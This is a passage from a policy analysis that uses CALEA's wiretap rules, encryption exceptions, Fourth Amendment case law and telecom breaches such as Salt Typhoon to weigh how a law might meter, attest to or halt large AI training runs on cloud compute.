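Some of the delay in carrying out CALEA came from arguments over who could choose the equipment. Section 103(b) leaves that choice to the companies. A law enforcement agency may not require "any specific design" of equipment, services or features, and it may not forbid a company to adopt one. Under the same section, a carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

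The House Judiciary Committee pointed out that earlier drafts of the bill would have barred companies from introducing any service that police couldn't tap. Under the final version, a company can introduce such a service if making it comply isn't reasonably achievable. Only a court can block the service, and only on the same grounds as for any other enforcement order.

Wireless carriers later introduced push-to-talk service before they could intercept the calls. Some carriers admitted to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that this had made some surveillance impossible. The FBI could complain, but it had no power to block the service.

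### Required results and required designs

CALEA imposes functional requirements, which specify what a system must be able to do, rather than design mandates, which specify how to build it. The House committee said that not every part of a network had to be tappable, as long as agents could intercept each communication somewhere. A compute law would impose a functional requirement if it made providers measure each large customer's operations to within 10 percent, but making every provider install Nvidia's monitoring software would be a design mandate.

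The distinction is harder to apply when only one product is available. SBC, a large telephone company, asked the FCC for more time beyond June 2002 to make its Siemens switches comply. It expected the FBI to argue that there was no technical reason to reject a Siemens product called Plan C. SBC answered that the FBI had based its opinion on tests with a small rural carrier, whose network was very different from SBC's. It also argued that CALEA prohibits the government from dictating a carrier's network architecture, and that forcing SBC to use Plan C would do so.

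SBC was right that the FBI couldn't order it to install Plan C. But the FBI could cite Plan C as evidence that compliance was possible, and SBC still had to deliver working wiretaps. If the FCC had refused to give SBC more time and no other product existed, the functional requirement would have had the same effect as an order to install Plan C.

Letting companies choose their own designs also means that more designs have to be developed and tested. According to the inspector general's office, each combination of carrier and manufacturer needed its own CALEA solution, and some carriers bought the same kind of equipment from different manufacturers in different parts of the country. One mandatory design might have been cheaper to develop and test, but a mistake in it would have affected every network. The idea also had opponents, including a witness who told Congress in 1997 that lawmakers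 had to make clear to the FBI that the bureau "cannot dictate the design of the nation's phone system."

For compute, a regulator could publish a list of meters that have passed its accuracy test and accept any other meter that passes the same test. SBC's complaint is a reason to test on large clusters as well as small ones. Providers would have less choice over attestation, because the chipmaker has to build it in.

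### Four encryption cases

Before CALEA passed, a senator warned that the government would like "trap doors into all encryption technology" that its suspects might use (U.S. Senate, *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*, 1992). CALEA didn't provide them. The House committee wrote that a carrier could sell encryption without keeping any ability to decrypt it, and that the bill was not a first step toward limiting encryption.

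A carrier has to decrypt only if it both supplied the encryption and has the key. The table applies this rule to four cases.

| Case | Company supplied the encryption? | Company has the key? | Must it decrypt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carrier encrypts calls and keeps the keys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A customer encrypts calls with their own device | No | No | No |
| A messaging app encrypts messages from end to end | Yes | No | No |
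| A cloud customer uses confidential computing | Usually | No | No |

A carrier that sells encryption and holds the keys must give agents a readable version of the call. If it sold the same encryption but only its customers held the keys, it would have no duty to decrypt. A carrier can therefore avoid the duty by designing its service so that it never has the keys.

When a customer encrypts calls, the carrier still has to deliver the scrambled signal and the call-identifying information. Agents would know whom the suspect called and when, but not what they said to each other.

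With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys. CALEA exempts the messaging company both because messaging software counts as an information service and because the company can't decrypt the messages. The Act covers the broadband company that carries the messages, but doesn't require it to decrypt them, because it didn't supply the encryption and has no key.

CALEA doesn't apply to the cloud customer's provider, so the last row shows what would happen if a compute law copied CALEA's rule. Even if the provider had sold the customer the whole arrangement, including the protected machine, it would have no duty to decrypt, because the hardware prevents the provider from getting the keys.

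### The "going dark" campaign

The FBI began pressing for changes as people moved from telephone calls to internet services. In February 2011, its general counsel, Valerie Caproni, told a House subcommittee about a growing gap between the surveillance that courts authorized and what agents could carry out (Caproni 2011, *Going Dark*). CALEA didn't cover webmail, social networks or peer-to-peer services, which connect users directly instead of through a central hub. Companies with no duty to prepare could take months or years to comply with an order, and some never fully managed to.

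Caproni gave two examples. The Drug Enforcement Administration broke up the drug-smuggling side of an international organization but couldn't prosecute the arms-trafficking side, because the target's communications provider had no way to intercept communications. In a 2009 child prostitution case, agents didn't seek a wiretap order because the social networking site the suspect used couldn't have carried it out. He was still convicted, but Caproni said the case was weaker and the sentence lighter than they might otherwise have been.

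In both examples, the obstacle Caproni described was a provider with no interception system. The examples are better evidence for extending CALEA to more companies than for requiring anyone to decrypt messages. Caproni said that solving the problem didn't require "fundamental changes in encryption technology," and that the government would develop individual solutions for the most sophisticated criminals.

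She also complained about the carriers that CALEA did cover. When one couldn't carry out an order, the FBI usually built its own intercept to save the investigation. The FBI then couldn't get an enforcement order against the carrier, because CALEA allows one only when police have no reasonable alternative.

The FBI's proposed update became much milder between 2010 and 2013, according to a New York Times report that NDTV republished as *FBI pushes for easier monitoring on Internet*.

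| | 2010 plan | 2013 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Internet communication companies build in a way to carry out wiretap orders | Companies carry out wiretap orders or pay fines |
| When it starts | Before any order | After a first order or a warning from the Attorney General |
| Encryption | Companies that help users encrypt messages always keep a key | Services that fully encrypt messages between users can keep operating |

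The 2010 plan was a capability mandate, while the 2013 plan was closer to an order to assist, backed by a penalty. Officials expected that most small startups would never receive a notice. A company that received one would have 30 days to consult the government on technical problems. The strictest fines would start at $25,000 a day.

Sanchez (2013), in *FBI's Latest Proposal for a Wiretap-Ready Internet Should Be Trashed*, objected that the government wanted to penalize online services for giving their users too much security. The reported exception for fully encrypted messages partly addresses this objection. But it was still a good objection for companies that offered peer-to-peer internet calls without a central hub, because the 2013 plan would also have extended CALEA to those calls, and the companies might have had to redesign their services to make the calls tappable.

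The Obama administration was on the verge of backing the FBI's plan in May 2013, but the plan never became law. *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994*, an overview by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recounts that an earlier FBI push to cover all online communications software failed after an uproar. The encryption exception has not changed since 1994.

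### US officials on encryption in 2025 and 2026

American officials have recently defended encryption more than they have attacked it. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, opposed a British demand for access to Apple customers' encrypted data. Slashdot's *US Legislators Complain About Secretive British Court and Apple Encryption* (2026) reports that two American politicians, one from each party, were still criticizing the secrecy of that case in September 2026.

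In December 2026 the National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the companies supported the government's call for upgrades. This is only weak evidence about whether the government wants access to encrypted data, because a government can want encryption that no foreign power can break and still want American companies to keep a key.

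Officials use encryption themselves. In November a House Democrat was investigating Justice Department employees who used encrypted messaging apps for official business, according to ABC News' *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging apps like Signal is scrutinized* (2026).

Congress could still weaken encryption indirectly. Senator Josh Hawley announced in July 2026 that he had added the STOP CSAM Act, a bill on child sexual abuse material, to the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the act threatens everyone who uses encrypted messaging. As of December 4, Congress was likely to vote on the defense bill the following week.

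Investigators can also get around encryption by hacking a suspect's device. Law360's *Dems Seek GAO Review Of Federal Agencies Hacking Americans* reports that Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar want Congress's auditors to review this practice. Hacking would be a poor substitute for compute oversight. It may work against one suspect under a warrant, but a regulator that checks every large customer can't reasonably hack them all.

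### Copying the exception into a compute law

If Congress copied section 103(b) into a compute law, providers could keep selling services whose contents they can't inspect, and no enforcement agency could stop them.

Cloud companies already offer encryption for data in storage, in transit between machines, and while a chip is processing it. Amazon has automatically encrypted new files in its main storage service since January 2023, and Google also encrypts stored data by default. Under CALEA's rule, a provider that manages the keys would have to decrypt the data. But Lu describes how customers can hold their own keys, and Microsoft promises not to give its encryption keys to any government or build in a back door.

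Encrypting stored data isn't enough to hide a training run, because chips ordinarily have to work on decrypted data. Confidential computing protects data while chips work on it, though companies do this in different ways. Google encrypts data during processing, and Microsoft isolates the work in protected hardware. Amazon designed its system so that its own staff can maintain it only through a short list of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

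Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer some form of confidential computing on AI chips, but there seems to be no public count of how many chips customers run this way. Full protection probably isn't yet routine for AI work, though this is a guess from gaps in what companies sell. The 2025 audit prototype on Amazon's cloud used a protected environment that had no GPU, and Google doesn't offer attested execution to Vertex AI customers.

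A law could easily replace the guess with a reported figure, because a provider knows which machines it rents out in confidential mode. But an overall percentage could be misleading. A provider with 160,000 chips in constant use supplies about 1.4 billion chip-hours a year. If 5 percent of those were confidential, that would be about 70 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations on the chips in the earlier examples. Providers should therefore report confidential use separately for each very large customer.

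Congress would have three main ways to deal with work that providers can't see. It could accept the loss of visibility and rely on meters, require hardware to attest to a few facts, or restrict confidential computing for very large jobs.

### Relying on meters

Confidential computing doesn't hide rental records, because the provider still has to assign the chips and bill the customer. Power sensors outside the machine also keep working, although access to the chip's own sensors would depend on how the manufacturer designed the confidential mode.

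Metering would let customers keep their trade secrets, and providers could begin with records they already have. Metering would also avoid the legal claim that forcing a provider to write decryption software is compelled speech.

However, a meter can't show whether a customer followed a rule about content. Suppose a law forbids training a model on the genomes of certain dangerous viruses. A provider could report exactly how many chips a biology company used without knowing whether the company broke the law. Lu describes a tradeoff between what is easy to measure and what best indicates danger, and notes that some potentially harmful models don't need much compute.

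Regulators could ask the developer instead, much as police can seize a suspect's phone when the carrier can't decrypt the messages. This would help much less with a developer that lies or hides.

### Attesting to a few facts

An approved program could run inside the customer's protected machine and send a signed answer to a specific question, such as whether the job was training a model. The provider and the regulator would never see the code or data. Lu suggests that chips could also report how much computing a customer did and where, while collecting only what is needed to check compliance.

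This is the most attractive option in principle because it uses confidential computing for oversight instead of weakening it. A customer could prove that it followed a rule without giving inspectors access to its model, and might welcome this as an alternative to a visit from them.

Programs for recognizing AI training are still prototypes. Customers would also have to let government-approved software into the environment they had paid to keep private. A flaw in the software could leak the data it was supposed to protect.

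Even a few facts can reveal a lot if the program reports them often. Hourly readings over a 29-day run would produce 696 numbers and could show when the developer paused, restarted or changed its methods. A single total at the end would reveal less but arrive too late to stop the run. A reasonable compromise is an alert when the customer passes a threshold, followed by a total at the end.

The law should list the questions the program may answer. Otherwise a regulator could add new ones through a software update, and a narrow check could gradually become general surveillance.

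### Restricting confidential computing for very large jobs

A stricter law could forbid confidential computing on clusters above a set size, or allow it only if the provider or a third party held a key. With a minimum of 29,000 chips, the law would affect very few customers, and they would be the ones whose work regulators most want to check. The provider could then help inspectors examine the code and data instead of guessing from power use.

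But these customers also have the most to lose from theft, because a finished frontier model is a valuable target for spies. The restriction would remove a layer of protection just as the model became worth stealing. If undisclosed training is dangerous because the resulting model could do great harm, a stolen copy is dangerous for the same reason.

Even with access, an inspector couldn't tell what a model can do by reading its parameters. The training data and code would be more informative, but the inspector would still need time and expertise to make sense of them.

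As with metering, customers could split up their work to stay under the size limit. Lu adds that people with bad intentions could encrypt their data themselves, but that would help them less, since they would ordinarily have to decrypt it before training.

This option would also depart from CALEA. Section 103(b) keeps law enforcement agencies from banning a feature, so Congress would have to impose the restriction itself or explicitly authorize a regulator to do so.

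Congress should probably start with meters for every covered provider and fund trials of limited attestation on large clusters. If the trials succeed, Congress could let very large customers keep confidential computing, provided their machines attest to the listed facts. Until then, a regulator that needs to know what is inside a confidential job would have to find out from the customer.

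## Keeping the capability separate from the legal authority to use it

A provider that can inspect or stop a customer's work needs rules about when it may do so. CALEA made carriers build surveillance equipment but left the rules for when the government may use it to the Wiretap Act, the pen register statute and foreign-intelligence law. Judge Tatel held in 2000 that neither the FCC nor the industry can change the evidence or procedure the government needs to get legal authorization for surveillance.

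| Law | What agents can get | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act | The content of calls | Probable cause, and that other methods have failed, look unlikely to work or are too dangerous |
| Pen register statute | Numbers dialed and similar records | An officer's certification that the records are likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Communications in intelligence cases | Usually probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent |

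For a wiretap, the judge must find probable cause that the tap will pick up communications about a specific crime, and that the suspect commonly uses the phone or someone is using it in the crime. For a pen register, the judge checks that an officer has made the required certification but doesn't weigh the evidence behind it. The standards differ so much because the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that the Constitution doesn't protect dialed numbers, which callers voluntarily give to the phone company. Congress later required a court order anyway.

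The equipment can do more than any one order allows. For example, it can provide antenna location, which agents can't get with a pen register order alone. Industry and privacy groups argued that Congress would not have required a capability "that the surveillance laws do not authorize the government to use." Judge Tatel called the argument interesting but insufficient, because CALEA defines call-identifying information differently from the pen register statute.

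This flexibility is also a weakness, because Congress can expand the authority once the equipment is in place. In 2001 it extended the pen register statute to internet addressing without amending CALEA. Congress could likewise allow a compute meter built to find large training runs to be used in ordinary criminal cases or trade enforcement. The law that creates the meter should therefore list the permitted uses. Congress could still add to the list later, but only by amending that law.

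### Section 105 and the employee at the switch

Section 105 of CALEA requires carriers to ensure that nobody can activate an intercept on their switching premises without lawful authorization and "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee." The rule restrains the carrier's own staff as well as the police, since a technician can't lawfully switch on a tap without an order. The FCC writes the detailed rules, and in 2025 it briefly interpreted the section as imposing a broader duty to secure networks.

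The employee can check that an order names the right phone and hasn't expired, but can't overrule the judge on whether the suspect deserves a wiretap. "Other lawful authorization" also allows for emergencies, when the Wiretap Act lets agents start some taps first and apply to a judge within 48 hours.

Still, someone at the company can limit what police obtain, as happened in the case behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police looking for a bank robber got a warrant for Google's location records on phones within 150 meters of the bank. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police then asked for more data and account details on all 19, and nothing in the warrant stopped them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that the police shortened the list only because Google insisted. They got further data on nine people and the names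 of three.

A compute law could easily apply section 105's rule to a halt by requiring a valid order and a named employee to carry it out. The rule doesn't work for a meter that runs all the time, so the law would instead have to control the release of readings. It would require an employee to approve each release and the provider to log who approved it.

### A ladder of access for compute

Wiretap law distinguishes mainly between content and records. Compute needs more levels, because a customer's name is far less sensitive than its unreleased model, and stopping a job is more drastic than learning about it. This table shows the legal process the government could currently use at each level when the customer rents from a cloud company.

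| Level | Example | Process available now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, address, means of payment | Subpoena | The list doesn't mention the customer's owners |
| Usage totals | Chip-hours, operations | Subpoena for session times and types of service, court order for other records | The court order requires a criminal investigation |
| Workload type | A finding that a job is probably training | Court order, if the provider already has the finding | Nothing makes the provider produce one |
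| Contents | Data, code, model weights | Warrant, or notice to the customer plus a subpoena or court order | The provider may be unable to decrypt them |
| Order to stop | Suspension of a customer's job | No general process | Nearly everything |

Most of these rules come from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers email companies and any "remote computing service," which sells computer storage or processing to the public. Congress had in mind businesses that sent their data to another company's mainframe, but the definition also fits a GPU cloud well.

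Under the U.S. Code, the government can use a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval, to get a customer's name, address, payment details, session times and types of service. Chip-hours arguably fit this list, but a provider could reasonably insist on a court order before handing over detailed operation counts. To get that order, the government must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation, a higher standard than for a pen register but lower than probable cause. The government doesn't have to tell the customer about either request. The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow an order that is too burdensome.

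The Act's rules on contents cover what a customer sends to the provider and anything "created by means of computer processing" of it. Training data fits the first description, and model weights seem to fit the second. The rules apply only if the provider holds the material solely to store or process it and has no permission to access it for other services, so a managed training service with broader access might not be covered. The Act lets the government get some contents with less than a warrant if it notifies the customer. Investigators generally get a warrant anyway, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution protects email stored with a provider.

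Congress wrote this system for criminal investigations, so it is a poor fit for regulatory inspections. Failing to report a training run isn't a crime unless Congress makes it one, so a regulator checking compliance often couldn't get the court order. If a statute gave the regulator subpoena power, the regulator could learn who the customer was and when they used the service, but little else.

The Act also covers only information that a provider already has. The government can ask a provider to preserve its records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while it seeks legal process. But it can't use these requests to make the provider install a power sensor or classify a job. Access to workload-level information would need a new rule, probably one requiring a judge's order for each named customer, because classifying a customer's jobs reveals more about the customer than billing records do.

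A developer that trains only in its own data center isn't selling computing to the public, so the Act doesn't apply to that work. Investigators would have to serve a subpoena or warrant on the developer itself, which would alert it.

### Stopping a job is different from listening

A wiretap leaves the suspect's telephone service running, but an order to stop a training run cuts off the customer's service. The Stored Communications Act does not give the government power to issue such an order. An injunction or economic sanctions might work against a particular customer, but there is no general procedure for halting a workload.

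The Constitution usually requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes their property. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city utility had to tell customers how they could dispute a bill before it cut off their power. A company with a contract for 25,000 chips would have a good argument for similar protection if the government ordered its compute provider to cut off access to them. If the provider suspended the company on its own initiative, under its terms of service, the company would have a contract dispute instead.

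Advance notice could defeat the purpose of a halt, because the customer could copy its latest checkpoint and resume elsewhere. One possible solution is to halt first and hear objections afterward, as federal law allows for surface mining. A 1977 statute lets federal inspectors immediately stop a surface mine that poses an imminent danger. The operator can then ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981).

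A compute law could similarly let a senior official issue a written order for an emergency halt, and a judge would hold a hearing within five days. The order would expire unless the judge extended it, and the customer could appeal. If there were no emergency, the hearing would come before the halt. The provider should save a checkpoint before stopping the machines, so that the customer can resume from it if it wins. Even with a checkpoint, five idle days on 25,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost $6 million.

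The law would also have to say who pays for a mistake. After an illegal search, a criminal defendant can ask the court to exclude the evidence. Excluding evidence doesn't help a company whose training run the government wrongly stopped if prosecutors never charge it. Compensation would help the company and make officials more careful. But it might make them too cautious in a real emergency, so the government should pay from a general fund instead of the regulator's own budget.

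### What the Fourth Amendment protects

Under the Fourth Amendment, the government usually needs a warrant to conduct a search, which generally means invading an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. In 2025, Lu applied this test to compute monitoring and concluded that the amendment probably protects encrypted contents but not usage metrics.

The argument about metrics relies on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to dialed numbers in *Smith*, and lower courts have extended it to internet addresses and the "to" and "from" lines of emails. Lu expects them to do the same with usage logs and records of compute purchases, because providers use these for routine business.

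That reasoning is strong for chip-hours but weaker for readings that a provider would collect only if the law required them. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they used a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house. A power sensor that reveals what a computer is doing works on a similar principle. *Kyllo* depended heavily on the special protection of the home, so a court might well refuse to extend it to a data center. Still, a mandate to classify workloads is more open to challenge than a mandate to keep billing records.

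Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data clearly expect privacy in its contents. It is harder to say whether that expectation is reasonable. Supporters compare encryption to locking a briefcase, and one federal court has likened encrypted files to items in opaque containers. Another court gave weight to a laptop's encryption but upheld the search for a different reason. When Lu wrote, courts had not settled the question for cloud data.

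Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy. As Lu recounts the argument, encrypting a message is like putting it into code or another language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Critics reply that encryption works more like a lock, because an outsider can learn a language or guess a simple code but can't guess a modern encryption key.

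Kerr has a point that making a message hard to understand is different from preventing the government from obtaining it. But this argument addresses only whether encryption adds protection. A customer's stored files might be protected anyway, just as a letter in a sealed envelope is protected whether or not it is written in code. The dispute matters most when the government has already obtained the encrypted data lawfully and wants to decipher it.

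### When a provider becomes the government's agent

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a private company can generally search its customers' files without violating it. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as a government agent. Courts use several different tests to decide this.

Lu draws on cases about child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but doesn't require them to look. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files, because no law required the scanning. Another court accepted Facebook's statement that it had an independent business reason to monitor its platform.

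A duty to report training runs that a provider already knows about would therefore probably not make it an agent, but a duty to scan customers' data or models probably would. Providers monitor their machines for performance and security, but Lu found no public sign that they examine what models their customers are training. If they started examining this the day a law took effect, they would struggle to show that it was their own idea.

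This is an awkward result for a capability mandate, whose purpose is to make companies do what they otherwise wouldn't. But it matters only if the company's action would be a search. If the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect usage totals, a provider can count chip-hours for the government without violating it.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the government needs a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. A regulator could avoid this dispute by treating a classifier's flag as a reason to ask for a warrant, never as permission to open the customer's data.

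Providers might try to solve these problems by adding consent to monitoring to their terms of service. Courts also disagree about whether such terms are enough. One held that a user of Microsoft's file storage had agreed to scanning, while the court in the 2010 email case doubted that ordinary terms would remove a customer's protection. If a law made every large provider include the same monitoring clause, it would be hard to call the customer's agreement voluntary.

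### The Supreme Court's 2026 decision

Lu wrote before *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court ruled on June 29, 2026 that police conducted a search when they obtained the location records from Google. The Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine, reasoning that the records were highly revealing and that phone users don't "share" them with Google in the normal sense of the word. It also rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

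The decision strengthens Lu's conclusion about contents. The U.S. Supreme Court compared location records to emails and documents that people reasonably regard as their own, even when a company stores them. Training data on a rented server is more like those documents than like a list of dialed numbers. Because the Court allowed no exception for small amounts of protected data, a regulator probably couldn't avoid the warrant requirement by reading only a sample.

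The decision probably doesn't protect usage totals. The majority distinguished *Smith* without overruling it, and relied on the fact that people can hardly live without phones. Renting 25,000 chips is a business decision, and the bill reveals little about anyone's private life. Before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court had held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Fallon, a lawyer in private practice, cites that ruling as a sign of how aggressively some courts still apply the third-party doctrine.

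Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have asked whether the records were the user's own "papers or effects," as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains. That approach could help AI companies, because a model is valuable property whether or not renting chips is part of daily life. Gorsuch also suggested the Court might be giving the third-party doctrine a "quiet burial," at least for smartphones. Lawfare, a legal publication, cautions that this doesn't guarantee much practical protection, because reasonable searches are lawful.

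In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr called *Chatrie* an "expansive pro-privacy opinion." The decision didn't settle the older argument about encryption, because the case concerned data that Google could read.

### Does automatic reporting end the separation?

CALEA equipment sends the government no data until someone with legal authority requests it. If a compute meter automatically sent every customer's readings to a regulator, the statute would authorize all the disclosures at once, without anyone having to request them or any employee deciding whether to release them.

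Providers mostly can't give the government a routine feed of customer records voluntarily. The U.S. Code (2010) bars a company that sells remote computing to the public from knowingly giving customer records to any government body, with exceptions such as customer consent and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Congress would therefore have to authorize a routine feed explicitly. If usage totals are unprotected, the Constitution might well allow such a feed, so it could be lawful and still remove the safeguard that CALEA's structure provides.

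The best argument for automatic reporting is that individual orders require suspicion, and a run split among several providers may not look suspicious until a clearinghouse adds up the totals. This justifies sending totals, but not workload readings or contents.

The separation between capability and legal authority depends on what the provider sends to the regulator. A single report when a customer passes a threshold preserves some separation, because Congress has fixed the trigger and the contents in advance and the regulator receives nothing about smaller customers. With a live feed of every customer's use, almost no separation remains, because the regulator could search the feed for any purpose, including ones Congress never considered when it required providers to meter use.

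The clearinghouse could also work somewhat like the first step of the Google warrant, where the police saw anonymous data before they got names. Each provider would report totals under a code, and an independent body would assign one code to all the accounts with the same owner. The regulator could see that four accounts added up to 10²⁶ operations, but it would need a judge's order to learn whose they were. The codes would do little to hide the biggest customers, since few companies can rent 100,000 chips, but they would protect the many smaller ones. The regulator would also have to explain its suspicion to a judge before taking the next step.

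## Security risks of built-in access

Legal limits on a capability don't stop a spy or a criminal who breaks into the equipment. Many security researchers argue that a capability built for lawful use will eventually be used unlawfully, because it concentrates access to many people's information in a few places, the company must keep it available even when nobody has an order, and the people it affects can't tell when someone is using it.

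CALEA requires wiretap systems to reach any subscriber, be ready when an order arrives, and work unobtrusively. These features make the systems attractive targets and mean that a break-in may go unnoticed for a long time. Whether a break-in succeeds also depends on the company's defenses.

### The tapping of Greek officials

In March 2005 the head of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile phone company, told the government that someone had been tapping the phones of about 100 of the company's customers. The targets included the prime minister, the defense and foreign ministers, and an employee of the US embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, reconstructed the case from parliamentary testimony and other records. Blaze (2007), in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal*, called their technical analysis "terrific."

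Ericsson supplied Vodafone's switches and offered two programs for lawful wiretaps. One copied a suspect's calls and sent them to the police. The other was a management program in which employees entered each request, so an auditor could compare the requests with the active taps and find any unauthorized ones. A routine upgrade in early 2003 had installed the copying software even though Vodafone hadn't bought the management program.

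Shortly before the Athens Olympics in August 2004, intruders planted a program that used the copying software to send copies of calls to phones they controlled. The program also hid the taps from Vodafone's staff. The tapping lasted about seven months and was discovered by accident, when the intruders updated their program and some text messages stopped arriving.

The case supports all three premises. The intruders needed software on only a few switches to reach much of the Greek government, the tapping function was present even though Vodafone had no system for managing it, and the targets noticed nothing. But because Vodafone had only part of a wiretap system, the case is weaker evidence against installing a complete one. Regular audits with the management program might have exposed the taps, although intruders this skilled might have tampered with that program too.

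When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, nobody had identified the intruders. The switches kept activity logs for only five days. Vodafone wiped other access records during an upgrade and destroyed visitor books on its usual schedule. It also removed the rogue program immediately, which probably warned the intruders before investigators could locate their phones. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million.

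### What is known about Salt Typhoon

In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into US phone and internet companies. In November the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that police had requested under court orders.

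A senior FBI official gave more detail in December, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The hackers had entered the wiretap systems that CALEA requires, but those systems were one of several targets and not necessarily how the hackers first got into the networks. At two of the companies, the hackers had explored other parts of the network first.

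Other accounts make stronger claims. EPIC's *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024), from a privacy group, describes it as "widely believed" that CALEA's requirements made the attack possible. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026) reports that the hackers targeted top political officials through the wiretap systems, a connection the November statement doesn't make.

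| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Hackers copied information covered by court orders | Official finding |
| Hackers entered CALEA wiretap systems | A senior FBI official said so |
| Hackers first got into the networks through those systems | Unproven, and apparently untrue at two companies |
| Hackers used those systems to target politicians' calls | Press reports |
| CALEA's requirements made the attack possible | A common belief, but not an official finding |

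Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules* (2025) gives an official estimate of at least 600 affected organizations in more than 80 countries. That estimate covers the whole campaign, and nobody has published a count of the wiretap systems the hackers entered.

A list of wiretap targets is valuable to a foreign intelligence service even without recorded calls, because it can show which of the service's agents the FBI has noticed. The government's own copy is at risk too. In February 2026, the FBI began investigating an intrusion into a system that held surveillance data and personal information about people under investigation. The Justice Department later classified the intrusion as a "major incident," according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026).

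A breach of an FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers, according to two people familiar with the case cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). Press reports linked the intruders to China, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm this. The FBI said the intruders had gained access through a third party. Better security at the phone companies would not necessarily have protected this data.

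### The FCC's 2025 ruling and its reversal

In January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC responded to Salt Typhoon by reinterpreting section 105 of CALEA, which says that only an authorized employee may activate an intercept. The FCC ruled that the section requires carriers to protect their networks from unlawful interception by anyone. It said carriers were unlikely to comply without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access, and requiring multifactor authentication. Carriers had to apply these throughout the company, because an intruder could enter through an ordinary office system and reach the surveillance equipment from there.

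The FCC withdrew the ruling that November by two votes to one. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the order that rescinded it, argues that Section 105 covers only interception within a carrier's "switching premises," and that interception means capturing communications as they happen, not stealing stored data. The order also concludes that the agency could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, which it had not adopted.

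In the order, the FCC also called the ruling vague and ineffective. It preferred voluntary cooperation, and noted that carriers had agreed to fix known flaws faster, review who had access to their systems, and share more information about threats. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the carriers' trade associations welcomed the decision and said the ruling had hindered their security work. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, writing that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop hackers backed by a foreign state.

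The FCC probably had the better reading of "switching premises" in November. But a duty limited to those premises isn't enough. By the FBI's account of the two companies, the hackers reached the wiretap systems from elsewhere in the network. Congress made carriers build a sensitive capability without clearly requiring them to protect everything connected to it. A compute law should state that duty explicitly so that a regulator doesn't have to infer it 30 years later.

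The FCC's rescission of its January ruling is in legal doubt. In July 2026, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that the rescission was a rule that the FCC had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The FCC had not submitted it, according to GAO's *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). GAO itself can't reinstate the January ruling, however.

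Congress is considering a voluntary approach. In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which the government and industry would write recommended security practices within 18 months. Carriers could choose to have independent assessors certify their compliance (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee advanced the bill on November 18, but Democrats, who take control of the Senate in January, boycotted the meeting. Johnson (2026) describes the bill's fate as uncertain in *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*.

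### The researchers' case and the reply

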